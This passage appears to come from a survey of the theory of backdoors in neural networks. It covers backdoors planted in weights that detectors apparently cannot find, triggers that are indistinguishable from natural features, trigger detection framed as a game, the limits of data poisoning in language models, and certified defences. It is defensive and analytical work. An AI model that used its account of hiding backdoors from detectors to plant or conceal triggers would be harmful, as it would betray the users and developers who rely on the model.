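*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to pretrained image classifiers like those people download from public hubs. Proving undetectability requires a range of clean models to compare with the backdoored one, but a pretrained model is a single fixed set of weights. The researchers therefore add random noise to some of the clean model's weights and show that, under certain conditions, this almost never changes its answers. The backdoored model has the same kind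 of noise plus a faint pattern. Telling it from a noisy clean copy is at least as hard as Sparse PCA.

The attack's average success rate ranged from 60.8% to 99.6% in tests on three architectures and three datasets. Three detectors, including Neural Cleanse, flagged backdoored models and noisy clean copies at similar rates. The average difference was 0.12, where 1 would be perfect detection and 0 would be guessing.

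However, some of the backdoored models were noticeably worse at their ordinary work. ResNet-18, a common image network, averaged 86.8% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 dataset as a clean copy with added noise and 78.3% with the backdoor. A customer who knew what accuracy to expect could often have noticed the drop. The vision transformer, a more recent design, lost only 0.2 percentage points on the same dataset. The proof applies as layers become very wide, so it doesn't guarantee how well hidden a backdoor will be in a network of a particular size.

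The proof also does not rule out a simple check. An investigator who has the original release can subtract its weights from the suspect model's and see that someone changed the final layers. They may not be able to tell whether the change is harmless noise or a backdoor, but they can ask the supplier why it is there.

#### Undetectable even with unlimited computing power

The proofs so far don't rule out a test that works but is impractically slow. Bogdanov and colleagues rule out even such a test for one class of deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed set of random weights that compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$. The later layers must roughly preserve the distances between their inputs. The network's inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range.

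Let $\varepsilon$ be the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, which measures how much their probability distributions differ. If a model is equally likely to be either, any test, however slow, is right with a probability of at most

$$\frac{1+\varepsilon}{2}$$

Bogdanov and colleagues show that $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{m/n}$, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. If we ignore those factors, compressing a million numbers into 100 makes $\varepsilon$ about 0.01, so even the best test would be right only 50.5% of the time.

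The attacker's secret is a change that can be added to any input while barely affecting the output. Without the secret, finding such a change is computationally infeasible, though someone with unlimited computing power could find it by trying every possibility. Even then, finding one wouldn't prove that anybody planted it, because networks of this type that nobody has tampered with almost always contain such changes by chance.

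This backdoor makes the model produce nearly the same output for two different inputs, which could, for example, fool an image-matching system. It doesn't let the attacker choose the answer. The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary language models, because training changes their early layers.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* does cover language models. It relies on obfuscation, which rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. Bogdanov and colleagues say that this approach is far from practical, and that even the honest models to which the backdoored ones are compared have to contain obfuscated programs. The result therefore doesn't show that anyone could hide such a backdoor in an ordinary language model.

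### When a trigger is just another feature

Searching for poisoned training data has a limit that doesn't depend on cryptography. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large image dataset, and left the correct labels unchanged. After training, the classifier was more likely to label a picture of something else "cat" if a hat was added to it.

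The same dataset could have come from people who like photographing cats in hats. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball" even if nobody has tampered with the classifier. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that a defender cannot distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature in the data without making assumptions about the data or the attack. They support this with examples rather than a formal proof, but the problem is real, because a detector that flags every unexpected association will also flag innocent ones.

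Existing defences already make such assumptions. Activation clustering assumes that poisoned examples form a separate group inside the model, and Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

The function $g(k)$ is the model's average score on examples with a given feature when $k$ training examples contain that feature. The score measures how strongly the model prefers the label given in the dataset. A successful attack has to raise $g$ a lot with few examples, so the trigger feature's strength must be high at some point. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have reason to remove it first.

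If the trigger is the strongest feature, as assumed, and a simple formula predicts accurately enough how each training example affects the model, an exact search is guaranteed to find all the poisoned examples. That search is too slow in practice, so the researchers use an approximation.

They tested the new method on CIFAR-10 with eight versions of a backdoor. In one, the trigger cut accuracy to 19.9%. Removing the most suspicious tenth of the data and retraining brought accuracy on triggered images back to 85.1%. Activation clustering left it at 19.7%, and spectral signatures raised it only to 31.0%. In all eight tests, the new method restored accuracy on triggered images to at least 83%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

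The method also required training 100,000 small models for each test, which would be impossible with large language models. In one test, the assumption failed at first because the trigger already worked so well that adding more poisoned examples made no difference. The researchers fixed this by training on smaller samples, but they had found the problem by looking at the poisoned examples, which a real investigator couldn't identify.

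### Catching a trigger without finding the backdoor

A defender may not need to decide whether a model has a backdoor. It may be enough to recognise a triggered input when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original function $f$ from some class $\mathcal{F}$, and a distribution of inputs.
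2. A trigger $x^*$ is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function $f^*$ from the class that differs from $f$ at the trigger, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to tell which.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the highest probability of success they can guarantee is

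$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor", and 1/2 is what guessing achieves. The number $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, which measures how flexible its functions are. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label "yes" or "no" in every possible combination. For example, the class of rules that answer "yes" to all numbers above some threshold has a VC dimension of 1. Some rule in the class gives any single number either label, but no rule labels 3 "yes" and 5 "no".

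Detection is therefore reliable when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. If $d$ were a billion, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in a billion. A backdoor triggered by a rare phrase might meet that condition, but one triggered by a common topic wouldn't.

In the proof, the defender trains a new model to imitate the suspect model on random inputs. These almost never contain the trigger, so the new model doesn't learn the backdoor. If the two models give different outputs for the input in question, that input is probably a trigger. The defender repeats this several times and takes a majority vote. Haselhorst and colleagues' activation matching follows similar reasoning.

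The general version of this method takes exponential time. But Christiano and colleagues also prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defender can detect triggers in those functions. Detection is sometimes easier than learning, as with decision trees. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, and a rare exception usually requires a long series. If the inputs are uniformly random, the defender can check how many tests the tree used.

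The positive results do not extend to classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation. If secure obfuscation and one-way functions exist, no efficient defender can do appreciably better than guessing for logic circuits in general. The positive results also require the attack to work for a randomly chosen trigger, whereas a real attacker can choose one that suits them. Without this restriction, the defender might have no way to tell which function was the original.

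### Why poisoning can't plant an unlearnable trigger

An attacker who only poisons data has less freedom. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that the attacker plants through the labels of training examples. If training on $m$ labelled examples produces a model that recognises the trigger in new inputs, a defender with $m$ labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and get an equally accurate trigger rule. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that no efficient method could learn.

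Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers. In the easy version, the trigger was a large number at one secret position. The attackers' models distinguished triggered from untriggered lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. In the hard version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, much as some encryption does. Both sides' models scored about 50%, no better than chance. The attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples but couldn't recognise new triggers.

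Defenders also countered three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern of words. This matters because blocking inputs one by one wouldn't work when an attacker can produce endless new ones in a given style.

However, reconstructing a trigger rule isn't the same as detecting a backdoor. In the proof, the defender has labelled examples, while a real investigator may have one suspicious log entry or none. Kaneko also tried gathering examples with an existing trigger-recovery method, using triggers that required up to ten separate strings to appear together. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

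The proof doesn't cover attackers who optimise the training inputs, as Bouaziz and colleagues did. The proof probably doesn't cover Hu and colleagues' most effective poison either, because that poison described the trigger in prose instead of demonstrating it with labelled examples.

### Which results apply to which attacker

The proofs of undetectable backdoors assume an attacker who constructs the weights or controls the random numbers used in training. Kaneko's proof assumes an attacker who can only supply labelled examples, and most experiments on backdoors in language models also use poisoned data. This difference in assumptions resolves the apparent conflict between the two sets of results. Christiano and colleagues do let the attacker choose the altered function directly, but their defender only has to judge one input.

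| Attacker | What they control | What the theory implies |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who posts web text or contributes training examples | Part of the data | With enough labelled examples, the developer can learn to recognise a trigger planted through labels |
| A company that sells a dataset | The whole dataset | The same, and the buyer also has the data to inspect |
| A company that trains a model for a customer or uploads a finished checkpoint | Data, code, random numbers and weights | For the network types in the proofs, an efficient test of the weights may do little better than guessing |
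| An insider with access before release | Potentially all of these | The same, but the developer may have an earlier checkpoint to compare |

A customer who downloads a checkpoint usually can't tell how the supplier made it. The supplier may only have fine-tuned it on poisoned examples, or may just as well have edited the weights directly. The direct edits researchers have tested on language models often left traces that detectors could find, so scanning is still worthwhile, but it can't rule out an attacker who uses a better method.

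### What a certified defence guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that an attack below a certain size will fail. The main kind for poisoning is the vote among models trained on separate parts of the data. Khaddaj and colleagues cite a version by Levine and Feizi. Suppose the winning answer to some input gets $a$ votes and the runner-up gets $b$. One added example can change only one model's vote, which narrows the gap by at most two. The answer is therefore safe from any $r$ added examples if

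$$a - b > 2r$$

If 100 models vote 70 to 30, no set of 19 added examples could have changed the result. This holds regardless of what the examples contain or what the trigger looks like, so the defender doesn't have to assume that a backdoor differs from a natural feature.

The certificate applies to one answer at a time, and it doesn't show that the answer is correct or that the data are clean. Resisting more poison takes more models, each trained on less data. Khaddaj and colleagues note that many features that matter for accuracy appear in only a few examples, so most of the models may never be trained on them. In practice, the method can't certify answers against more than small attacks without losing much accuracy.

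The developer also has to do the training. Someone who downloads a finished checkpoint can't obtain this certificate by testing it, and the certificate wouldn't cover weights that an insider edited after training.

Goldwasser and colleagues offer a different guarantee, which holds even if the supplier is malicious. The user smooths the model by averaging its results over noisy copies of each input. Two inputs that differ by much less than a chosen distance $\sigma$ then get almost the same output, so a backdoor that relies on such small changes stops working even if nobody has found it. But an attacker who knows $\sigma$ can design a trigger that makes a larger change, and raising $\sigma$ makes the model less accurate.
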